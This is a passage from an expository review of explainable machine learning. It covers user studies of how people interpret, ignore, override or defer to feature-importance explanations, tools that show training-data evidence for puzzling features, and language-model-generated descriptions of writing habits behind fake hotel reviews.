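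In their view, people who ask for explanations usually expect to judge a model by comparing the explanation with what they already know. This worked for asthma because doctors knew a lot about it. It also worked when Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier of wolves and huskies relied on snow in the background, which is obviously not part of a wolf.

Intuition is useful here because people know many things that are not in a model's training data. No statistic in the pneumonia records would have shown that the asthma patients survived because of intensive care. But intuition can also lead people to reject a sound feature because it is unfamiliar, or to accept a false one because it fits their beliefs. Selbst and Barocas consider this a particular problem for machine learning, which is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have thought of.

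People can also invent reasons too easily. While writing about the wolves and huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and they realised that the story would have been just as convincing with either animal. In another example, the sepsis model gave the lowest risk to children who breathed about five times a minute less than the normal rate for their age. Wang and colleagues say this makes sense because healthy adults breathe 12 to 15 times a minute, towards the low end of the official range of 12 to 20. They may be right, but their evidence is about adults and the patients were children.

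A subtler weakness of relying on intuition is that people notice only the errors that look wrong. Suppose, in the invented example, that intensive care had reduced the death rate of asthma patients to 12% instead of 5%. With other patients at 11%, the model would have predicted a slightly higher risk for asthma patients, and probably nobody would have objected. Yet 20% of asthma patients sent home would still have died. The doctors noticed the problem only because treatment had worked well enough to make asthma appear to lower the risk.

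Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how they built the model, including what they chose to predict, how they collected the data, and which options they rejected and why. This could catch some errors that intuition misses. If the pneumonia team had written down that its model predicted deaths after whatever care each patient received, someone might have asked how care affected every feature, including those that looked normal. But documentation doesn't explain why a particular feature predicts the outcome.

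Some features will pass the available checks and still have no explanation. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study that found employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer. They say computer scientists tend to keep such a feature unless it is obviously flawed. The legal scholars they discuss would reject it by default, at least if it disadvantages a group protected by discrimination law and the employer can't explain its link to the job. Selbst and Barocas object that this could rule out a legitimate feature merely because nobody understands it yet.

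Intuition seems more useful for deciding which features to investigate than for deciding which to keep. If a feature seems wrong but is sound, investigating it takes some time, but rejecting it outright loses a good predictor. When the investigation finds no reason either way, the choice should depend on whom an error would harm and how much. A shop can keep an unexplained word as a feature in a program that sorts reviews, because a mistake there does little harm. Someone who loses a job offer because of the web browser they used is harmed much more and has no practical way to dispute the decision, so an employer should need a reason before using that feature, even if the predictions are somewhat less accurate without it.

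## What people do when they see the feature without a reason

Designers often show users which features mattered and leave them to make sense of the list. Researchers have seen people respond by inventing a reason, ignoring the list, overriding the model or following it anyway. For example, a clerk who sees "fit" in red beside a review might suppose that angry customers write about throwing a fit, or might skip the coloured words and just read the review. The clerk might also reject the prediction because the word looks harmless, or accept it on the assumption that the model has picked up a real pattern. In most of the studies, nobody had first established that the odd feature was sound, so it is easier to tell how people reacted than whether they were right.

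### Inventing a reason

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant, including a SHAP chart with a bar for each feature, and answered the same four questions about each. No single explanation could answer all four. For example, a SHAP chart shows whether the applicant's current number of loans raised or lowered the score, but not whether having more loans would help.

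Participants rarely noticed that an answer was missing. Four of the nine used the SHAP bars to predict how a change would affect the score. One reasoned that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low" and needed to rise, but a bar can also be negative because a value is too high. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct such mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that answered questions with the appropriate chart. Some participants thought a second chart confirmed what they had misread in the first.

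People may feel obliged to answer an interviewer's question. Xuan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 316 people could answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six of the ten questions. Participants who saw feature-importance charts with only a short note about their meaning got 49.3% of the questions right. A second group first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the chart, and scored 61.5%. A third group, whose practice chatbot also supplied a chart containing the answer, scored 76.0%. No group had a chatbot during the test. The chatbot groups spent over five minutes longer on the study, so practice may account for some of their higher scores.

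These participants invented facts about how the model would behave. The researchers did not ask them why a feature was predictive, but people can easily read a reason into a chart too. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) gives the example of a chart in which being 56 or older raises a jobseeker's predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The chart shows how the algorithm uses age, but a reader may take it to mean that age causes unemployment.

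Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people take in the importance a display shows. Fifty crowdworkers each looked at 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so they could separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of the word itself.

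Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But participants also gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, whatever their colour. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people were partly answering an easier question, namely which words they themselves would have considered important. One participant rated a red full stop 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. By the same logic, users would tend to see "fit" as less important than "great", even if both were the same shade of red.

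This suggests that people discount features that make no sense to them. It doesn't show that they invent reasons, because the researchers never asked for any. The effect of a word's meaning was also no longer significant in a later study with 60 other people, which used importance scores from a real model. Word length is a more trivial source of bias, but its effect was more robust. It affected the ratings in all three studies by Schuff and colleagues, and *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect with text from Wikipedia. Replacing the coloured words with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

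### Ignoring the explanation

The participant who gave the full stop a 3 had at least considered its colour, but other people disregarded an explanation altogether. One person Xuan and colleagues interviewed said of the SHAP chart, "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for", and used a different chart, even for questions that couldn't be answered with it.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) observed this more closely in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking 26 people to think aloud while using a model. Half of the participants judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon and teacher.

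Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a feature-importance display made with LIME. For the other eight, it was two similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer. The model was wrong on six of the 16 cases, more often than in normal use, because the researchers wanted to see how people handled its errors.

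Participants who felt sure of an answer and saw that the model agreed sometimes moved on without reading the explanation. This saves time and does no harm if the answer is right. But people who look at explanations only when they disagree with the model won't discover when it has relied on an artefact to produce the answer they expect.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants followed the AI in most cases when the researchers hid key features from them, at similar rates with and without explanations. Without a record of what participants were thinking, researchers can't tell whether they ignored the explanations or read them and found them unhelpful.

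### Overriding the model

Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the model. The first was about the outcome. A participant who knew something about trucking thought that drivers earned well and dismissed a prediction that contradicted this. The second was about features. Participants objected if a display showed age with less weight than education when they would have done the opposite. The third was about the limitations of AI. Participants became suspicious if a display showed a large weight for gender, or if the model had been wrong about both of the similar cases.

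The table shows how often participants were right. The model's own accuracy on these cases was 62.5%.

| Task | Alone | With feature importance | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Feature-importance displays did not significantly improve accuracy in either task. They made people more likely to agree with the model both when it was right and when it was wrong, which cancelled much of the benefit. Showing people similar cases also helped when the model was right, but didn't make them noticeably less accurate when it was wrong. With similar cases, people were more accurate than they or the model had been alone.

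Part of the reason is that the coloured words caught people's attention before they had formed their own view of a biography. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". Participants also had little basis for judging whether a weight was right, and they tended to defer to the model if they couldn't find fault with the display. Similar cases gave them something to check. If the model had been wrong about both, they had a concrete reason to doubt it. In this experiment, the model was never wrong about both similar cases when its prediction for the current case was right.

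In six decisions with feature-importance displays, participants gave a wrong final answer even though they had been right when working alone and the model was right too. The main cause was that they disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the exact size of a weight. Nobody made this mistake when the explanation showed similar cases instead.

Each percentage for an explanation type comes from only 104 decisions by 13 people, and most participants used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. They also did not select features for being unintuitive, so the study shows how people react to weights they dislike for any reason.

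A feature that makes no sense can also lower people's opinion of the whole model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a computer's answer. There was no real classifier, and the researchers fixed the answers so that either 95% or 70% were right. Some students saw no explanation. Others saw red boxes that supposedly marked what the computer had used. The boxes were either on telling features, such as ears and snouts, or on patches of fur and background. The students then predicted whether the system would be right on 50 new pictures.

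Students who had seen boxes on fur and background expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen no explanation, even though all of them could tell cats from dogs and see how often the system had been right. Boxes on ears and snouts didn't raise expectations above those of the students without explanations. A master's thesis by Papenmeier also found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust in a classifier with good or moderate accuracy. Displaying "fit" without a reason may therefore lead to less trust than displaying nothing.

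The students underestimated the system on the pictures they saw, but their doubts were reasonable. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could do well on one collection of pictures and fail on another. The new pictures came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test the situation where such doubts are most useful.

### Counsellors and college graduates

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* describes how an explanation affected whether people overrode a model in real work. Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union have to rate each newly unemployed person's risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for a year or more) as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's rating and risk score before making their own assessment. At three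 of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features that had contributed most to the rating, according to SHAP. The 77 counsellors at the other three saw no explanation. All of them could keep or change the rating, and they rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

The researchers inferred conflict from the behaviour of the group without explanations, rather than asking counsellors what they believed. They ran two LASSO regressions, which drop features with little predictive value. One found the features that best predicted the model's ratings, and the other found those that best predicted when counsellors raised or lowered a rating. The results conflicted for one feature, college education, which the model associated with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors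 tended to lower the ratings of college graduates. They therefore counted a case as a conflict if college education was among the six displayed features, or would have been if the counsellor had seen an explanation.

The main analysis covered 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk and adjusted for the model's risk score and the time of year. When college education was not among the six features, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be right than those without. When it was included, the gap widened by 10.4 points to 13.9.

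Most of the additional harm occurred when counsellors changed the rating. Displaying college education reduced accuracy by 21.5 points for ratings they changed and by 4.9 points for ratings they kept, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant. The 16.6-point difference was significant. But the explanation may have influenced which ratings counsellors changed, so the changed ratings in the two groups may have concerned different kinds of jobseekers.

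Displaying college education raised counsellors' confidence by 0.17 points on the five-point scale when they kept the model's rating, and lowered it by 0.16 points when they changed it. Counsellors who overrode the model after seeing the feature were making worse decisions, but they were also less sure of them.

The researchers think the cause is attention. When only a few features are shown, one that contradicts a counsellor's belief draws attention away from the others, and the conflict itself takes mental effort. For example, a counsellor might see that a degree has raised the risk of a 58-year-old who has been out of work for months, disagree, and lower the rating without considering the person's age. This is plausible, but the researchers had data only on decisions and confidence, not on what the counsellors looked at.

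In their earlier paper on the same experiment, Wan and colleagues found that counsellors became more confident in their assessments when the explanation showed features they already considered important. Wan and colleagues consider this extra confidence unwarranted, because a prediction does not become more accurate when its explanation matches what someone already thinks.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions because Wan and colleagues randomised the six job centres and not the 156 counsellors. They say technical limitations prevented them from randomising by counsellor, and argue that counsellors at different centres are comparable. An overall difference in accuracy between the centres would not explain the result, because the analysis compares cases with and without college education at the same centres. But the result could arise if graduates found work more easily around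 some centres than around others. With only three centres in each group, chance could produce such an imbalance, and thousands of cases from the same six centres do little to reduce the problem.

The measure of conflict is also crude. It depends on a single feature, so the effect could be due to something else about displaying a degree. It reflects counsellors' average belief, so a counsellor who agreed with the model about graduates would still count as having a conflict. The experiment continued into the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the job market was unusual.

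The researchers acknowledge that in other circumstances counsellors' beliefs might contain useful information that the model lacks, and that conflict between those beliefs and the model could then improve decisions. They recommend telling counsellors possible reasons why the model associates college education with a higher risk. Nobody in the experiment received such a reason, so we don't know whether one would have prevented the bad decisions.

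### Following it anyway

People can also find an explanation strange and still accept the prediction. Chen and colleagues studied participants who saw feature-importance displays while making decisions about biographies. In 17 of these decisions, the participants had been right on their own and the model was wrong. They adopted the model's wrong answer in ten of the 17. In three of those ten, they said they had little idea of the answer themselves, and in another three they agreed with the explanation. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the model anyway.

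A larger experiment suggests that an explanation can increase reliance even when its content should raise doubts. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants' suitability from 0 to 100. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features had affected the score.

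When the score was too low, the chart was also wrong. For one applicant, it showed the final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the grade on the CV was above average. The researchers hoped that participants would compare the chart with the CV and realise the score was wrong. Instead, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made participants feel they understood the algorithm better, but did not make them find the wrong scores more surprising.

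Participants did notice some of the errors. On average, their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points when its scores were wrong and by 15 when they were accurate, and they moved further from scores they hadn't expected. The charts weakened this correction. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation can convince people just by being present, whatever it contains. If so, some of these participants relied on the explanation while ignoring its content.

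This seems to conflict with the results from the job centres, where an odd feature led to worse decisions mainly when counsellors overrode the model. The strength of people's beliefs may explain the difference. In the think-aloud study, participants with a strong intuition about the outcome tended to discount the model, while those with a weak one tended to defer to it. Counsellors who deal with unemployment every day probably have firmer views about graduates than participants in an online study have about fictional applicants. But the two experiments also differ in many other ways, and neither measured how strongly each person held the relevant belief.

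In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before seeing an AI's suggestion and an explanation. When the suggestion differed from their choice, people without experience of AI switched to it 51.0% of the time if it was right and 40.2% of the time if it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 47.1% and 32.3%. Both groups could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but they rejected about half of the right ones and accepted roughly a third or more of the wrong ones.

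### When rejection is a mistake

Whether people should reject a prediction depends more on what they know that the model doesn't than on how odd the feature looks. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a prediction means choosing the other one. Suppose the word "fit" leads the model to classify 100 reviews as negative, and 70 of them are. A clerk who finds the word absurd and rejects all 100 predictions will be right 30 times instead of 70. Even if the word were useless and the model were right only half the time, rejecting all its predictions would be no better than accepting them.

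The clerk can do better by reading the reviews. Some will call the product "a perfect fit", a phrase that a model can't take into account if it treats each word separately. If the clerk finds 20 of the 30 positive reviews this way and overrides only those predictions, 90 of the 100 answers will be right. These rejections are correct because the clerk has information about the individual review that the model didn't use.

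The model already uses each jobseeker's education and has been trained on how past graduates fared. A counsellor who lowers the rating because she believes graduates find work easily is replacing the pattern in the data with a general impression. But if a jobseeker mentions an offer of a job starting on Monday, that is new information, and the counsellor should lower the rating whether or not college education appears on the screen.

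General knowledge can still be a good reason to object to the feature itself. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule knew how hospitals treated asthma patients, and that treatment affected every prediction that used the rule. Overriding the score for one patient would have left the error in place for the next. A user with this kind of knowledge should report the feature to whoever maintains the model, who should check it before anyone relies on it further.

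Often the user has only a suspicion, like the social worker who doubted that missing birth dates could protect a child. Raising every such score by guesswork could make the predictions worse, but accepting a low score without question could leave a child in danger. A social worker could reasonably report the feature and, in the meantime, read the child's file more carefully than the score alone would warrant, because an unnecessary hour of reading does much less harm than a missed case of abuse.

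## Giving a reason from the training data

A designer can supply the missing reason by showing people the data the model learned the feature from. Someone puzzled by "minutes" could see how many positive and negative reviews contain the word, read some of them, or look at the phrases it occurs in. Qu and colleagues built a tool for each of these approaches and compared them in the second phase of their 300-person study. All three tools show evidence for both labels, so users can weigh the positive uses of a word against the negative ones.

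### The label distribution

The simplest tool is a pie chart of the label distribution, which shows what share of the training reviews containing the word has each label. In the earlier invented example, "fit" occurred in 140 negative reviews and 60 positive ones, so the negative slice would fill 70% of the chart.

These shares depend on how many reviews of each kind the designer collected. Qu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a word unrelated to sentiment should have a share near 50%. Suppose a shop instead has 4,000 positive reviews and 1,000 negative ones, and customers mention fit at the same rates as before. The word now occurs in 240 positive and 140 negative reviews, so the negative slice shrinks to 37% and the chart seems to contradict the model. "Fit" is still a sign of a negative review, because 37% is well above the 20% of all reviews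 that are negative. With unbalanced data, a designer should add a second chart beside the first that shows the split for all reviews.

The chart also treats each word separately, so it can conflict with the weight of a feature that corrects another one, like the patient's sex in the earlier medical example. Qu and colleagues used only one-star and five-star reviews, so their charts leave out customers with mixed opinions.

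### Sampled reviews

The second tool lists 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contain the word, drawn at random from the training data. Because these numbers are always equal, the list hides the most important fact about "fit", which is that it is more common in negative reviews. If the tool instead drew 50 reviews at random from all those containing "fit", about 35 would be negative, and a reader could notice the imbalance without a chart.

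### Contextual patterns

The third tool reduces the reviews to contextual patterns, short phrases that show how people use the word with each label. To find the negative patterns for "minutes" in pet products, a program takes each negative review containing the word and tries longer and longer phrases around it, with up to five words on either side. BART, the language model that Qu and colleagues also used to estimate people's expectations, gives each phrase a probability of being negative. From each review, the program keeps the shortest phrase that scores above 0.8, if there is one.

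Suppose a customer wrote, "The toy broke within minutes of arriving." The table shows some of the phrases the program would try, with invented probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| minutes | 0.55 |
| minutes of | 0.52 |
| within minutes | 0.50 |
| broke within minutes | 0.97 |

The program keeps "broke within minutes" because the shorter phrases are too ambiguous.

After the last review, the program has a long list of phrases, many of them nearly identical. It selects the most frequent one first, then adds others that are frequent but differ in meaning from those already selected. To compare meanings, it uses a language model to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, then calculates the cosine similarity between the lists. The similarity is close to 1 for phrases with nearly the same meaning.

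One simple way to balance the two aims is to subtract a phrase's similarity from its relative frequency. Suppose the program has selected "broke within minutes". "Broken within minutes" is 90% as frequent and has a similarity of 0.95, so it scores −0.05. "Didn't last 5 minutes" is 50% as frequent but has a similarity of 0.30, so it scores 0.20 and the program selects it next.

Qu and colleagues list "broke within minutes" and "didn't last 5 minutes" among the negative patterns for the word "minutes", and "5 minutes to install" and "installs in minutes" among the positive ones. The tool shows up to five patterns per label, with three reviews per pattern.

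The probabilities in this procedure come from BART, not from the classifier that the tool is meant to explain. That classifier treats each word separately, and Qu and colleagues had removed very common words from its input. Lists of such words usually include "no", so the classifier probably received "no more problems" without the word that makes it positive. The pattern therefore gives people the reason from the data that they lack for "problems", but it does not describe how the model computes its answer.

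But the program keeps only phrases that sound like the label, so it can make the evidence look tidier than it is. It would drop a neutral phrase such as "after ten minutes" even if the phrase were common. For "fit", it would probably keep "perfect fit" as a positive pattern and "did not fit" as a negative one. Both are easy to understand, but no phrase can show that many satisfied customers never mention fit, so the user also needs to know how often the word occurs with each label.

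### The experiment

Qu and colleagues divided the 300 participants into six groups of 50. One group had no tools, and three had one tool each. The other two had the label distribution plus either sampled reviews or contextual patterns. These two groups also saw the number of reviews for each label or each pattern.

Each participant judged four words, two that predicted positive reviews and two that predicted negative ones. The 200 words came from the flagged lists described earlier, and one person in each group judged each word. Because each group judged the same words, the groups can be compared fairly, but one judgement per word in each group is too few to show which tool suits which kind of word.

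For each word, participants moved a slider between "very negative" and "very positive". The slider had no midpoint, so they had to choose a side. They then listed scenarios in which people might use the word to express that sentiment, and said whether the AI system should treat the word as strong evidence of it. They also rated their confidence in these answers.

A sentiment judgement was correct if it matched the classifier. Qu and colleagues also scored a joint judgement, which was correct only if the sentiment matched and the participant said the system should use the word. The group without tools got about 50% of the sentiment judgements and 25% of the joint judgements right, the same as would be expected from guessing every answer.

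The table compares each of the other groups with the group that had no tools. "Higher" and "longer" mark statistically significant differences.

| Tools | Correct sentiment | Correct joint judgement | Valid scenarios | Time on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | higher | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Reviews | no clear change | higher | higher | longer |
| Patterns | higher | no clear change | higher | longer |
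| Reviews and distribution | higher | higher | no clear change | longer |
| Patterns and distribution | higher | higher | higher | longer |

The label distribution helped people give the right answer without slowing them down, which makes sense because they only had to look for the larger slice. But it did not significantly increase their ability to list valid scenarios, their trust in the system or their feeling that they understood it. They also did not rate the tool as significantly more helpful than the first group rated an interface with no tools.

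People shown sampled reviews were the only group that took significantly longer over the whole set of questions, yet their sentiment judgements were not significantly better than guesses. A likely cause is that the samples contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Fifty reviews that share only the word "minutes" are also much harder to learn from than the examples that helped people in the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, which were two similar cases with the correct answers.

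Both combinations raised participants' ratings of trust, understanding, helpfulness, usability and agreement with the system. Only the combination of patterns and the distribution also improved all three measures of understanding, so it has the best support. None of the tools significantly changed the workload participants reported.

The evidence that combinations beat single tools is indirect, because Qu and colleagues compared each group only with the group that had no tools. The pattern group's joint judgements just missed significance (p = 0.056, against a threshold of 0.05), so the table probably exaggerates the difference between that group and the others. The study also made 95 comparisons, five for each of 19 measures. If the tools had no effect, about five of these would still be significant by chance.

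Participants rated their trust after seeing their own judgements beside the model's, which also complicates the ratings. People with the label distribution had matched the model more often, and learning this may have raised their opinion of it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people with only the distribution also matched the model more often and did not report significantly more trust.

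No tool made people significantly more confident. Average confidence was moderate in every group, including the one whose answers were no better than guesses. That group was probably too confident, so the same level of confidence was better justified in the groups that had learned something from the tools.

Participants rarely chose the ends of the slider, and those with only reviews or only patterns chose them significantly less often than those without tools. Qu and colleagues suggest that people gave more moderate answers because they had seen similar amounts of evidence for both sides, which would mean that these displays made a strong predictor look weak.

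### The reasons people wrote

Participants listed 3,447 scenarios, which were the study's only direct evidence of whether people could say why a word was predictive. A scenario was valid if it was relevant to product reviews, contained the word and supported the sentiment the participant had chosen. Three researchers tested these rules on 30 lists and reached moderate agreement. One of them then judged the rest.

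Under these rules, a participant could be wrong about the model and still list valid scenarios. Someone who thought "fit" predicted positive reviews could write "it was a perfect fit" and receive full credit. Participants who had reviews or patterns on the screen could also copy a phrase from them. A high score therefore shows that participants could find a plausible use of the word, which is easier than explaining why the word is more common with one label.

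Most of the scenarios (3,030) were examples of the word in use. Another 347 described its meaning or typical usage, such as "wait" indicating slow shipping. Eleven were about grammar or word form. One participant pointed out that the singular "star" is less likely to be praise than the plural in "five stars".

Participants rarely considered why a reviewer would bother to mention something; they did so in 56 scenarios, under 2%. One thought that people were more likely to complain about a part "as small as a seal". Users need this kind of reasoning to understand "fit" and "works", but none of the tools shows it to them. In three other scenarios, participants cited only the label distribution; one noted that "zipper" was associated more with negative reviews. Qu and colleagues did not count these explanations as valid.

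### When "yes" is always right

The main weakness of the experiment is that every word belonged in the model, so the correct answer to whether the system should use it was always "yes". The participants didn't know this, but anything that made them more agreeable would have raised their scores. A person who chose the larger slice of every pie chart and always answered "yes" would score close to 100% on both judgements without thinking about the reviews.

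The group with sampled reviews may show this effect, because its joint judgements improved significantly but its sentiment judgements did not. The reviews may have improved the sentiment judgements too little to detect, but they may also have made people more willing to say "yes", perhaps because people took a screen full of real reviews as proof.

Suppose a test contained ten sound words and ten artefacts. One user approves eight of the sound words and two of the artefacts, while another approves eight of each. Only the first user can tell them apart, but both would score the same on a test with only the sound words. A study has to include unsound features to show whether users understand the features or just agree more readily.

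Qu and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that numbers alone may lead people to "superficially accept" that a model is doing the right thing. They give this warning because seeing the label distribution made participants more willing to accept a word, but not significantly better at justifying it. They recommend also showing reviews or patterns.

This would make acceptance less superficial, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a designer collected most of the negative reviews in January and most of the positive ones in July. "Christmas" would predict negative reviews in both the training data and the test data, even if customers complained no more at Christmas than at other times. The pie chart might show 80% negative reviews, and the patterns might include "ruined Christmas". This combination, which did best in the study, would then give users a statistic and a memorable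 reason to accept an artefact.

All three tools use the same training data, so they repeat any fault in how it was collected. Patterns are particularly easy to misuse, because the program can find positive and negative phrases for almost any common word, even one that is useless as a predictor. Full reviews are more likely to expose the fault, provided they include details such as the date.

### Interactions between features

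An explanation can instead show how features work together in the model. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) presented a method for calculating how much one feature changes the importance of another, and applied it to two neural networks that had classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained language model classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In the pre-trained model, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" was negative by itself. The other network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", so it had apparently missed the negation.

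Two features interact if their joint effect on the model's score differs from the sum of their separate effects. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use a formula that, for two words, amounts to:

interaction = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

The table applies it to "no" and "problems" in two models, with invented scores in which positive numbers favour a positive review.

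| Words present | Model that adds weights | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| no | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| problems | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| no, problems | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **3.0** |

For the neural network, the interaction is 1.2 + 0.3 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.0, and showing it to users would explain why "no problems" is praise. In the model that adds weights, the interaction between any two words is zero. The classifiers that Qu and colleagues built are of this type, so their scores contain no interactions to show.

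A designer could instead train a neural network on the same reviews and show its interactions. These could suggest why the simpler model gives "problems" a positive weight, but they would describe a different model. A network that handles negation may treat "problems" as a negative word, as in the table, and so not have the unintuitive feature.

Qu and colleagues argue that interactions resolve only simple cases such as negation, because the methods for finding them deal with pairs of words. The method by Janizek and colleagues is limited to pairs, but Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping pairs into larger groups, so their method could treat "not very bad" as a unit.

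Larger groups still don't help when a pattern extends beyond the words in one passage. Qu and colleagues make this point in their later paper on hotel reviews, about both interactions and nearby phrases. "Chicago" predicts fake reviews because people who write them tend to give the hotel's full name, including the city. But a reader has no reason to find "Hilton Chicago" suspicious. The pattern-mining program would also have trouble with this phrase, since a language model is unlikely to give something so ordinary a probability above 0.8 of being deceptive.

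### Choosing a tool

Contextual patterns with counts are the best choice for words such as "minutes", "problems" and "money", whose sentiment depends on the words around them. "Money" appears in both "worth the money" and "waste of money", so users need the phrases to understand the word and the counts to see which use is more common.

For "fit" and "works", the label distribution matters more, but few users will infer the reason from a chart. The designer should add a sentence explaining that satisfied customers seldom mention fit or whether a product works. The designer could easily check this claim by counting how many positive reviews contain each word.

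The label distribution alone may be enough for a clerk who only wants to know which label a word points to. It is quick to read and improved people's answers. Because people may accept whatever it shows, the designer should use it only for features that have passed the soundness checks.

Sampled reviews are more useful to the person doing those checks, who has time to read them and needs the details that patterns leave out. The sample should match the true share of each label. If a word occurs in only six reviews, the designer should show all six, so that nobody mistakes a few coincidences for a trend.

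Interactions are worth showing when the model combines features and a user wants to understand a single prediction, such as why it classified a review containing "bad" as positive.

Data other than text has no phrases to mine, but the other two tools still apply. A chart of the pneumonia data would show that patients with asthma died less often than others. This is correct, but it could easily reassure a doctor who ought to be worried. The records of twenty of these patients would be more informative if they showed that the hospital had sent nearly all of them straight to intensive care.

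## Giving a reason in words with the help of a language model

Some features remain puzzling even after people have seen the training data. The best-known example is the word "Chicago", which is among the strongest signs that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used 1,600 reviews of 20 hotels, half of them fake. A simple classifier using only single words correctly classified 86.3% of the held-out reviews.

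Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected the first 800 of these reviews. Their paper, *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, includes two about the same hotel. The genuine one calls it "The James". The fake one calls it "the James Chicago Hotel" and later "the James Chicago", and adds that the couple will return to Chicago.

Showing users these phrases would explain little, because a delighted guest could have written any of them. The evidence about "Chicago" is a difference in how often the word appears across hundreds of fake and genuine reviews, and users need a general statement about how the writers of the two kinds differ.

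A language phenomenon is a statement of this kind. It describes a writing habit that makes several words predictive, such as naming the hotel and its city in fake reviews. That habit explains both "Chicago" and "Hilton", another word that hotel classifiers weight heavily. It also implies that the local city's name should be a sign of fake reviews elsewhere. When Qu, Guo and Wang trained a classifier on reviews from three other cities, the city names were again among the strongest predictors of fakes.

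Researchers described such habits before language models could. Lai and colleagues compiled a list from earlier papers, which had found, for example, that fake hotel reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones mention the bathroom or the location. Describing these habits required people who could study a model's weights and knew the research on lying. Qu, Guo and Wang (November 2025, revised 2026) tried to get the same kind of description from a language model.

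### Conjecture, then validate

Researchers gave a language model the 30 words that were strong predictors in all ten of their classifiers and asked what language phenomena might explain them. The answers were only conjectures, so the researchers then tested whether knowing the phenomena made it easier to tell fake reviews from genuine ones. If an explanation such as name-dropping only sounded plausible, looking for it should not help.

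In one test, four language models classified the Chicago reviews with and without the phenomena in their instructions. Including the phenomena raised accuracy by about 2 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. All four models were available by late 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the accuracies themselves are out of date.

Qu, Guo and Wang also tested whether the predictive words were necessary by having one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, classify the reviews using phenomena from three sources.

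| Source of the phenomena | Accuracy | Fake reviews found |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prior knowledge | 59.9% | 54.3% |
| A sample of reviews | 62.7% | 46.8% |
| The 30 predictive words | 69.6% | 58.4% |

The words did best by a wide margin. No model gained more than about 4.5 points, so Haiku 4.5 must have scored about 65% or more without any phenomena. The lists based on prior knowledge and sampled reviews therefore seem to have lowered its score. Qu, Guo and Wang suggest that the words summarise what the classifier learned from a large amount of data, which a model can't learn from a few reviews. Common beliefs about how liars write may also be wrong for hotel reviews.

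Even with the best list, Haiku 4.5 scored far below the 86.3% that Lai and colleagues' word classifier achieved on a held-out part of the same collection. The phenomena evidently capture only some of what such a classifier uses, so a user who learns them is unlikely to match it.

### Better than guessing

Qu, Guo and Wang describe the language models without phenomena as no better than guessing. This is too harsh, because half of the reviews were fake and the models got 55% to 67% of them right. The low figures were their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviews that are fake, with recall, the share of fake reviews that get flagged:

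F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

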